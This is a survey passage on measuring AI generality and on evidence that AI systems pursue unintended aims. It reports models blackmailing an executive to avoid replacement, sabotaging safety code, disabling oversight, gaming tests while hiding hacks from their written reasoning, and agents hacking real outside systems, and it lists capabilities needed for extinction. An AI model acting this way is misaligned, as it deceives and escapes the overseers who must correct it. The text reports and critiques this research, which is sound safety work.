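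Some of the failures hidden by an average score are very odd. According to *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025), almost all the models tested did little better than chance at telling one path of motion from another. Those models are now old, but newer models' results are still uneven. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) found that a single number could not place people and models on one scale. Most people solve abstract puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than guessing on graduate science questions, while many models do the reverse.

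That analysis therefore used four scales. At the end of August 2026, the best models were ahead of every group of human experts on scientific knowledge but behind the experts on abstract puzzles. The analysis had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. The experts' lead on puzzles may have been short-lived, since models had solved the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles by September.

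### Methods from animal psychology

The *Kinds of intelligence* programme at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence aims to map "the space of possible intelligences", whether biological, artificial or a mixture of the two. Its founders hoped the map would improve predictions about AGI.

Animal psychologists have long studied subjects that cannot explain what they do. A dog that picks the cup with food under it may remember where the food went or may just smell it, so the experimenter has to rule out smell. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) argues that AI researchers need similar controls to avoid overstating or understating what a machine can do.

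The Animal-AI Olympics of 2019 put this idea into practice. Deep learning had already mastered chess, but *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) called such successes only a first step towards agents that cope well with their surroundings. Entrants built agents that searched for food in a simulated three-dimensional arena. The test had ten levels of 30 tasks, each in three variants, making 900 in all. The first level required agents only to find food. Later levels changed the colours of the surroundings, turned out the lights for a time, or tested whether an agent understood that food still exists when it is out of sight. The organisers kept the tasks secret until developers had submitted their agents, so the agents could not have been trained on them.

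Researchers later gave 40 of the tasks to 59 children aged six to ten. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) reports that the children did significantly better than the best entrants. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) lists finding food, coping with the dark and judging quantities as exceptions. The quantity result is weak evidence of machine ability, because children found those tasks hard too.

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), researchers gave language models control of an agent in the same arena and compared their results on the 40 tasks with those of the children and the ten best entrants. The children still did best. Models have improved greatly since, so the result is weaker evidence about today's AI.

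*CogGym* (2026) compared 50 language models with people on 258 psychological experiments about common sense. Larger and newer models answered more like people, but they improved much more slowly on this measure than in mathematics and coding. On the text experiments, the best model's answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's answers, while the answers of one half of the human participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's. The comparison measures resemblance to people rather than ability, and a superintelligence might resemble people even less than current models do.

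### How the general scales work

Zhou and colleagues begin by rating the questions. They wrote a guide for each of 18 kinds of demand a question can make. Eleven are general abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two, how unfamiliar a question is and how long it takes, can make it harder without requiring a new ability. Each guide describes levels from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with three examples at each level. Another score measures how hard the answer is to guess.

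For example, in a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out that Sally will look in the basket may require level 4 in understanding other minds but level 0 in reasoning about quantities.

GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from the 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers also rated a sample and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

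The levels should also correspond to how many people can succeed. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l − 1) can answer a question at level l, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The Sally and Anne example fits this rule badly, because it is at level 4, where only one person in 1,000 should succeed, yet most schoolchildren pass it. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) try to match the levels to the world's population. They also warn that "human level" often means the level of whichever narrow group took the test.

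The next step is to run a model on all the questions. For each ability, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They work out what share the model gets right at each level and fit a curve, much as METR does with the length of tasks. In simplified form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

where d is the level of demand, a is the model's ability and k sets how quickly success falls as demand rises. When d equals a, the model succeeds half the time. The 18 values of a make up its ability profile.

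A profile, unlike an average, does not depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would pull its average below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

### A worked example

Zhou and colleagues compared the abilities of one of the 15 models in the study, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, with the demands of two mathematics benchmarks. GSM8K contains school word problems, and OlymMATH Hard contains difficult competition problems.

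| | Quantitative reasoning | Logical reasoning | Inductive reasoning | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.2 | |
| Typical demand, GSM8K | 2 | 1 | 0 | 90.5% |
| Typical demand, OlymMATH Hard | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 | 13.3% |

The model is at least two and a half levels above what GSM8K requires in every ability. Its score would barely change if its quantitative ability fell to level 3, but would drop sharply if it fell to level 1.

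On OlymMATH Hard, the model has a roughly even chance of meeting each demand, and many questions make all three demands at once. If the three chances were independent, it would succeed 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time. Abilities are not independent, so this figure is close to 13.3% partly by luck. Still, the calculation shows how a model can do far worse on a hard test than any one of its abilities would suggest.

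The example also helps with an old dispute about whether language models can reason. One researcher might test this model on GSM8K and conclude that it can, while another might use OlymMATH Hard and conclude that it cannot. Both results are correct, but the tests require different levels of the same abilities.

### How well the profiles predict success

To test the method's predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program for each model to estimate, from a question's ratings alone, the model's chance of answering correctly. They then measured how often the program gave a higher chance to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. On this measure, guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1.

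The program averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the full text of each question also scored 0.84 on familiar ones but only 0.69 on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore contain information that carries over to new material. But for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the program's score fell from 0.85 on familiar questions to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this drop to a shortage of very hard questions, which matters more as models improve.

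*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, used the same scales to follow 21 models over time. By its estimate, at least one model has passed level 5 on every dimension, and progress has been steady with no sign of a plateau. But no question in the collection is rated above 5, so the highest scores are extrapolations. The analysis also left out Anthropic's Claude models and all tasks involving images, tools or long projects. The post is good evidence that AI's abilities with text have grown broadly, but it does not rule out serious gaps elsewhere.

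### Cave's objection to ranking minds

A profile of 18 abilities avoids ranking minds by a single number. In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre gives historical reasons to distrust such rankings. He traces the idea that cleverer people have a right to rule back to ancient Greece. Aristotle argued that people who lacked reason were slaves by nature, and European colonisers later used similar claims to justify conquest.

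Intelligence testing developed alongside the same ideas. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet devised a test to find children who needed special teaching. American psychologists who supported eugenics, the movement to control who had children, turned it into a way of ranking everyone. The US Army tested 1.75 million people during the First World War, and the psychologist Carl Brigham used the results to rank races. He later admitted that his analysis was baseless, but by then it had helped bring about stricter immigration laws.

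Cave thinks this history helps explain the fear of superintelligence. People who have learned that the clever rule the less clever will readily expect clever machines to enslave them. Affluent white men have the most to lose from a more intelligent machine, because their privileges have long rested on a claim to superior intelligence.

This may explain why some people find the danger easy to believe in, but a belief with a disreputable history can still be true, and Cave does not argue otherwise. He takes no position on the science of general intelligence and does not want to abandon the word "intelligence". In a book review, *AI vs IQ*, he says he used to be sceptical about a coming leap to unimaginably intelligent machines, largely because of the quasi-religious awe around the idea.

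Superintelligence also does not require a single scale. A machine that beat the best people at each of the 18 abilities would rank above them however the abilities were weighted. The weights matter only when people and machines are each better at some abilities, as they have been until now. Cave's critique is therefore a better objection to loose talk of "human-level" AI than to the idea of superintelligence.

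It also weakens the step from intelligence to power. Cave quotes a 2014 article in which Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". He replies that intelligence tests leave out leadership, charisma, altruism and much else that people value. The same reply applies to Price's claim that humans dominate other species because of their intelligence. But a machine might learn to lead and persuade too, so the reply complicates the argument that intelligence leads to power but doesn't refute it.

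Carlsmith's argument requires a system to excel at only some tasks. One that could break into computers and copy itself might do enormous damage even if it failed at tasks that a child finds easy. Cambridge Blog's *Warning intelligence not included* (2017) argued that the more immediate danger came from autonomous systems with too little intelligence to cope with unpredictable situations or learn what people value. An uneven system may be more dangerous than a balanced one if its power to act exceeds its understanding. To keep control permanently, a system would need a wider range of abilities, because it would have to run the power stations and chip factories unless people did that work for it.

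### Abilities beyond the human range

Tests of generality can show whether some important ability has stopped improving well short of the human level, which would suggest that superintelligence is distant. The results so far mostly suggest the opposite, although common sense has improved slowly and physical skills have been tested much less. The results do not establish when superintelligence might arrive, because nobody knows how many important abilities the tests leave out.

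At their highest levels, the general scales also have too few people to compare machines with. By the rule of thumb, only one person in a billion, or about eight people alive today, could answer a question at level 10, and probably nobody could at level 11. Zhou and colleagues propose a second guide for levels 5 to 10 and above, but no human results could show whether its highest levels were right. Tests can show when a machine overtakes the best people at something, but they are much worse at measuring how far ahead it is.

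People can test a system more capable than themselves in fields where an answer is easier to check than to find. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades, and mathematicians could verify the proofs. Nobody has a comparable check for political strategy, where a less capable judge may be unable to tell a brilliant plan from a foolish one because both look odd.

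A low score is also becoming harder to interpret. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that some models can now detect when researchers are testing them and change their behaviour. If such a model fails a test, the score alone would not show whether it lacks the ability or is holding back.

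## Experiments and incidents in which AI systems pursued unintended aims

The theoretical argument about losing control of a superintelligence assumes that training can produce aims nobody intended. Since 2021 researchers have tried to produce such aims deliberately, first in simple game-playing agents and then in language models. In 2026 AI companies also began to report unplanned cases.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

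*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment with the agent that ran past the coin. The study was led from the University of Cambridge and presented at a machine-learning conference in 2022. The researchers trained small neural networks to play arcade-style games from the pixels on the screen. A program kept generating new levels, so an agent could not succeed by memorising moves. The agent earned a reward of 10 for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles on its way to the right-hand end of the level, where the coin used to be.

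Other games gave similar results. One agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had apparently learned to seek the colour rather than the shape. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers moved it to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it usually gathered every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys brought no extra reward. This result comes closest to the theory of instrumental convergence, because the agent kept pursuing a means to its reward even when it was no longer useful.

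It may seem odd to credit such a simple network with a goal, but Langosco and colleagues defined the term without referring to wishes or feelings. They compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. The probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal is

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

where the sum runs over possible goals R, and η(R) is how plausible each goal was beforehand. A similar sum over mechanisms that pursue nothing gives p_device(τ). An agent has learned the wrong goal if it earns little reward in a new setting while p_agent is, on average, larger than p_device. An agent that merely blunders about also earns little, but its path gives no reason to think it has a goal. The researchers could calculate these quantities only in a very simple grid world. In the arcade games they had to judge the goal from the agent's behaviour.

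Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go after it much more reliably. Even when trained without those levels, the agent collected more coins than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so it had not learned to ignore coins completely.

Ordinary training can miss such a fault because it aims for a high average reward. If the coin is out of place in one level in 1,000, an agent that always ignores it loses at most 0.1% of the average, too little to affect training much. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that instead minimizes the agent's largest regret on any level, where regret is the best possible reward minus the reward the agent got. An agent that misses the coin has a regret of the full 10 points on that level, however rare the level is. The paper proves that an agent with close to the best average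 reward can still have the wrong goal, but not if training succeeds in keeping its largest regret small. In grid-world tests, regret-based methods were more robust than the standard one, though they did not always find the best solution.

Both remedies need training situations in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. These are easy to arrange with a coin but much harder with an AI system that works across a whole economy, because its developers may not think of the wrong goal until the system acts on it.

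### Bad conduct that spread beyond its training

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed that narrow extra training can change a language model's behaviour broadly. They further trained existing language models on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the models open questions about other subjects, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the retrained version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original gave none. The researchers called this effect "emergent misalignment".

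A follow-up paper, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a Chinese model that anyone can download. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but the examples presented it as educational. In the educational examples, the assistant produced the same kind of insecure code, and only the apparent reason for it changed. The models therefore seem to have generalised from what the examples implied about the assistant's character, so that training on one sort of dishonesty led to others.

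The result is good evidence that training can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. It is weaker evidence about goals, since a model that gives a hostile answer may not be pursuing a goal. The researchers also chose the eight questions because they brought out the effect, and most of the answers to them were still harmless.

An Anthropic study published in November 2025 came closer to ordinary AI development, because no one trained the model on examples of bad behaviour towards users. Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to game programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from the company's own development work where those tricks could work. The model learned to cheat, as expected, and at about the same point it began to do worse on tests of other misconduct. For example, when the researchers asked it to help with the code for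 a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Anthropic then tried to correct the model with its usual training on conversations. The model behaved well in conversations after that, but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that gaming the tests was acceptable worked better. It went on gaming them, but the spread to other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. This agrees with the result for educational code. A model that has permission to use a trick seems not to learn that it is the sort of assistant that cheats.

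### Blackmail in an invented company

In June 2025, Anthropic tested whether AI models would harm an employer under pressure. It gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and access to email at an invented company. In the best-known version, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

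The researchers also removed the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's. The blackmail almost disappeared, which shows that the models were responding to those pressures. In another version, Claude had to consider whether the situation was real before acting. It used blackmail in 55% of the trials where it concluded that the events were real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

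Those last two figures may mean that models behave worse when they think the stakes are real, which would make laboratory results too reassuring. But Claude itself judged whether the scenario was real in each trial, so the two groups of trials may have differed in other ways. For instance, a model that had already started to reason like a character in a thriller might be more likely both to treat the story as real and to carry it to its dramatic end.

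Anthropic said, in an account reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. It attributed the harmful behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and ruled out confusion or error. The rates at which the models behaved this way do not establish that explanation. The scenario also left the model few options and showed it a compromising secret, so the 96% rate does not estimate how often an AI office assistant would blackmail anyone.

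### A penalty that mostly changed the wording

Much of the evidence about a model's reasons comes from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run that shows how unreliable this evidence can become. During the run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

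Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run in which a penalty had access to the model's reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before.

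A rough calculation shows how misleading the wording had become. It assumes that there were 100 hacks at the start and that the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects the number of hacks.

| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 | up 26% |
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 | down 10% |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11 | 46 | about four times as many |

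The problem had grown by about a quarter, but someone who judged the run only by its vocabulary would have thought it had shrunk by more than half. The calculation is approximate, because the features and the hacks may not have risen together.

Because certain words were penalised, training favoured reasoning that left them out, just as it would have favoured shorter answers if length had been penalised. The model need not have been hiding anything on purpose, but people who read its reasoning to check on it still learn less. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

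### The comparison with talking apes

In July 2025 twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), the best-known criticism of this kind of work. The paper examined claims that AI systems "scheme", meaning that they secretly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. It found that the research resembled attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

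Those attempts seemed at first to succeed. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee named Nim, then recorded and counted everything Nim signed, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs, most of them repeated requests for an orange. The evidence fitted a simpler explanation, that the animals had learned to keep signing until they got what they wanted. Funding for the research soon collapsed.

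Summerfield and colleagues saw several of the same weaknesses in studies of scheming. Many relied on striking anecdotes, and some lacked a control condition that would show how often the behaviour occurred without the suspected cause. Researchers often had no clear theory of how to distinguish scheming from more ordinary behaviour. They also described models as having motives, such as an intent to deceive, which assumed the conclusion the studies were supposed to test.

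In one well-known experiment, researchers gave models a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told them that "nothing else matters". The models then learned that their developers wanted something different, and that disabling an oversight mechanism would let them pursue the original goal. Some models disabled it. But a model that disobeys its developers after such an instruction may be following the instruction too literally. Its aim came from the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about whether training gives models unintended aims of their own.

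The written reasoning is also weaker evidence of motives than it seems. In one group of studies, researchers gave models a hint about the right answer to a question, and the models often switched to that answer. Their reasoning mentioned the hint only 20% to 30% of the time. Some researchers interpreted these omissions as attempts to deceive, but people can also fail to notice what influenced their answers.

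These criticisms apply to some experiments much more than to others. The studies of wrong goals and of spreading misconduct did not tell the model to pursue anything at all costs, and they included comparisons that rule out some of the duller explanations:

| Experiment | Comparison | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Coin game | Coin moved in 2% of training levels | Agent pursued the coin much more reliably |
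| Insecure code | Secure code, or insecure code presented as educational | No spread to other subjects |
| Gaming programming tests | Instructions said that gaming was acceptable | Gaming continued, but spread much less |
| Blackmail | No threat and no conflict of goals | Blackmail all but disappeared |
| Penalised reasoning | Similar run without pressure on the reasoning | Talk of hacking stayed about constant |

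The blackmail study is the most open to the criticism, despite its control, because its scenario was so contrived. Its defenders can reply that it tested what models can and would do in a bad situation, much as engineers crash cars to see what would happen to the passengers. Observing ordinary use can also miss rare behaviour. If a model did something dangerous in one session in 100,000, a team that watched 1,000 sessions would have only a 1% chance of seeing it, but a company that ran ten million sessions a day could expect 100 cases daily. This is a good reason to do such experiments, but their results do not estimate how often the behaviour happens elsewhere.

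People can also defend the language of motives as shorthand, since an agent that disables its monitoring is dangerous whatever the cause. The cause still matters for predicting what the agent will do next. If a model blackmails an executive because it has a lasting aim of staying in operation, it will probably resist replacement in other ways too. A model that is completing a familiar kind of story should behave differently when the story changes. Most of the experiments so far do not distinguish between these explanations.

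Summerfield and colleagues wanted better methods because they took the risk seriously. They accepted that reinforcement learning often produces unwanted behaviour when the reward is badly specified, and that models are trained on many accounts of human scheming. A year later, their institute reported one of the most troubling incidents.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misconduct by its agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

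Many people called the July attack a "warning shot", a small and survivable example of the loss of control that researchers had long predicted. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception. Hobbhahn asked what to expect from much more powerful models if developers could not contain this one. An unnamed OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time.

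Newport blames the developer instead. He argues that OpenAI took a common type of software agent, gave it dangerous features, removed its restrictions and ran it in a poorly enclosed environment because the company badly wanted a good result on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who used to audit safety in nuclear plants, also told Booth that the test environment was not truly sealed off.

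The negligence and "warning shot" readings are compatible. Bengio and colleagues listed three requirements for loss of control. Negligence explains one of them, the setting that gave the agents access, but not another, their propensity to go outside the task. The "warning shot" reading is about that propensity and the likelihood that some developer will be careless again. Newport's strongest point is that the agents were doing an extreme version of their assignment, because their developers had asked them to do well on a hacking test and they cheated by hacking. The incident is therefore a good example of reward hacking, but not evidence that the agents had formed an independent plan to gain power. When Booth's report came out, OpenAI had not published the agents' instructions or said how long the agents had been running, so outsiders could not fully judge the incident.

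A similar dispute followed four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of this error and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retracted that position, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

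The original explanation was fairly reasonable, since a model that believes every computer it can reach is part of an exercise may attack a real one by mistake. But the explanation depends on what the model believed at each point, because a model that notices signs of a real system and carries on has done something worse.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute is harder to explain that way, because the institute had deliberately turned on internet access. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly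 be between about 11% and 35%.

This rate applies only to a demanding hacking task without safeguards. Anthropic's searches suggest that serious cases are rare across its wider testing. The company first searched about 141,000 records of security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents. It then scanned about 481 million records from testing and training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an automatic filter selected. The second search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. However, most of those 481 million sessions probably gave the model no opportunity to do such harm, and a search that relies on Claude to recognise Claude's misconduct could repeatedly miss the same kinds of misconduct.

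Counts of published incidents are even harder to interpret. Laws in California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but Booth explains that the laws cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Companies therefore decide whether to disclose most cases. OpenAI's total of 19 may reflect unusually bad behaviour by its agents, unusually thorough searching or unusual openness. Nobody can use that total to compare developers without knowing how many cases other companies have found and kept private.

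### Whether unintended aims last

The argument about a superintelligence depends on aims that persist when circumstances change and when people try to correct them, so isolated misconduct is not enough to support it. The nine runs of the British test show a tendency that recurred in separate sessions. They do not show that one aim continued from session to session, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the runs were part of a common plan.

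A recurring tendency can still be dangerous. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a fault in one copy is present in all, and a company may run millions at once. Those copies could do a great deal of damage without a shared plan, but they would be much less likely to keep control of the world afterwards, since that would require them to work together against people trying to stop them.

The evidence about correction is mixed. A small change in the training levels largely corrected the coin-seeking agent's behavior. But Anthropic's usual remedy for reward hacking and Google's penalty removed the signs of misconduct more readily than the misconduct itself. This resembles one of the main worries in the theory, but it can happen without the model understanding its training and trying to resist it.

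Dragan and Popa report that Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub wrote that most language models at the time were "pretty well aligned", but that he remained very worried about future ones. The experiments are consistent with both views. Misconduct that is rare and easy to notice in today's models could be more serious in a system that was better at choosing when to misbehave.

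### METR's review of the current risk

Anthropic regularly publishes a report on whether its own models could cause a catastrophe. In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). To support the new rating, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm. The report also argues that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model did try to cause a catastrophe.

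METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and on alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

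The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company redacted nothing and that they did not change any conclusions. Anthropic had an interest in a favourable verdict, so its decision to allow the criticism to be published makes the review more credible.

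METR's earlier reviews also found the risk low, for slightly different reasons. METR (2025) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk of catastrophic sabotage, partly because of experience with previous models and partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities. Its main disagreement was that the model could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. In March 2026, METR (2026) judged the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". It said its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

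The argument that models are safe because their abilities are limited weakens as models improve, and weeks of safe public use provide no evidence about a model that its developer has so far used only internally. A low estimate of the risk from models in mid-2026 is therefore compatible with a much higher estimate for a superintelligence. But the low estimate counts against the view that the incidents of 2026 brought the world close to an existential catastrophe.

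Evaluators would need better evidence about the aims of more capable models before reaching a favourable verdict on them. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but she says it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game those tests. If it has, the scores are a product of reward hacking, and the models that learned to game the tests most thoroughly would score best.

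## Scenario studies of how loss of control could lead to extinction

An AI system that escaped human control would still be far from killing everyone, because people are dispersed and can respond to a threat, as Ó hÉigeartaigh stressed in *Extinction of the human species*. If a disaster killed 99.99% of the world's eight billion people, about 800,000 would survive, and a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, according to *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by Michael Vermeer of RAND. If only one person in a million survived, about 8,000 would remain, though they might be too scattered to find one another.

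An argument that loss of control could lead to extinction has to show that an AI system would be hostile or indifferent to people and also explain how the harm would reach the last survivors. Scenario studies try to provide that explanation by describing a sequence of events in enough detail to show which steps might fail.

### How a local failure becomes a global catastrophe

CSER's best-known tool for this work comes from *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, which Avin, Wintle and colleagues published in 2018. According to the anthology that reprinted the paper in 2024, it provided a framework for much of the centre's research. The paper classifies risks by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. In a large asteroid impact, for example, the food system fails for lack of sunlight, dust spreads the damage through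 the atmosphere, and people fail to prevent it because they cannot deflect the asteroid.

The classification has seven groups of critical systems, three groups of ways a disaster can spread and four levels of human failure, from individuals to relations between institutions. That makes 84 broad combinations, and Avin and colleagues hoped that searching through them would reveal dangers nobody had considered. The classification also shows where one precaution would help against several disasters. For example, food production that does not need sunlight would save lives after an asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war.

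"Weaponised artificial intelligence" is one of their eight sample scenarios, but the method also works for loss of control. In an invented example, agents built on a single company's model run the electricity grids of many countries. Training has unintentionally given them the aim of keeping their own data centres running, whatever the consequences. During a shortage, they divert power to the data centres and lock out the engineers who try to restore the supply.

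| Part of the classification | In the example | What might block it |
|---|---|---|
| Critical system | Electricity, and with it water, hospitals and food distribution | Manual controls, local generators, food stores |
| Global spread | Every copy has the same fault, and copies move through communication networks | Different models in different countries, grids that can disconnect |
| Individual failure | Operators trust a system that has worked for years | Regular practice at running the grid without it |
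| Institutional failure | The developer cuts its testing short, and the regulator also has the job of promoting AI | A regulator with no stake in the industry |
| Failure between institutions | Rival governments hide early faults from one another | An agreement to share warnings |

The conflict of interest in the fourth row has a precedent. Avin and colleagues point out that before the Fukushima nuclear accident, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry also promoted it. The situation in the last row is more likely if countries are racing to build AI. Rendall and colleagues expect such a race to weaken both safety practices and regulation.

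This disaster could kill billions of people and still leave many alive. Avin and colleagues distinguish "higher-level" systems, such as utilities and health care, which keep the population at its present size, from "lower-level" ones, such as the working of the body's cells, which everyone needs to live. A grid failure damages only the higher level. People who grow their own food might barely notice it, while the agents would lose the workers who maintain their power stations. To cause extinction, the agents would have to make the planet unfit for life or hunt down the survivors. The safeguards in the table would also protect less well against a superintelligence, which could plan around them, than against a natural hazard.

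### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 RAND report by Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, examines the final step. They began as sceptics, hypothesising that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", and tried to prove themselves wrong. They asked whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try, and did not count disasters that left survivors.

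They chose three dangers that people commonly regard as existential:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. Even if it launched every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive.
- **Engineered pathogens.** They could not establish that this would cause extinction, but could not rule it out. The main obstacle was that communities would isolate themselves, and AI would then have to reach each one.
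- **Deliberate heating of the climate.** They concluded that this could in principle make the whole Earth uninhabitable. But according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they also found it unclear what part AI would play.

Because the third result might refute the hypothesis, the team could not confirm that humanity is safe from extinction by AI. They did not show that humanity is at risk either, because they never found a complete path to extinction with AI as the cause. Their framing of the question made a clear verdict unlikely. A single conclusive scenario would have refuted the hypothesis, but it is very hard to be conclusive about machines that do not exist. Any number of failed scenarios would still not prove the hypothesis, since the next one might work.

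The study's most useful result is a list of four things that an AI system would need in order to cause extinction in any of these ways:

1. the objective of causing human extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

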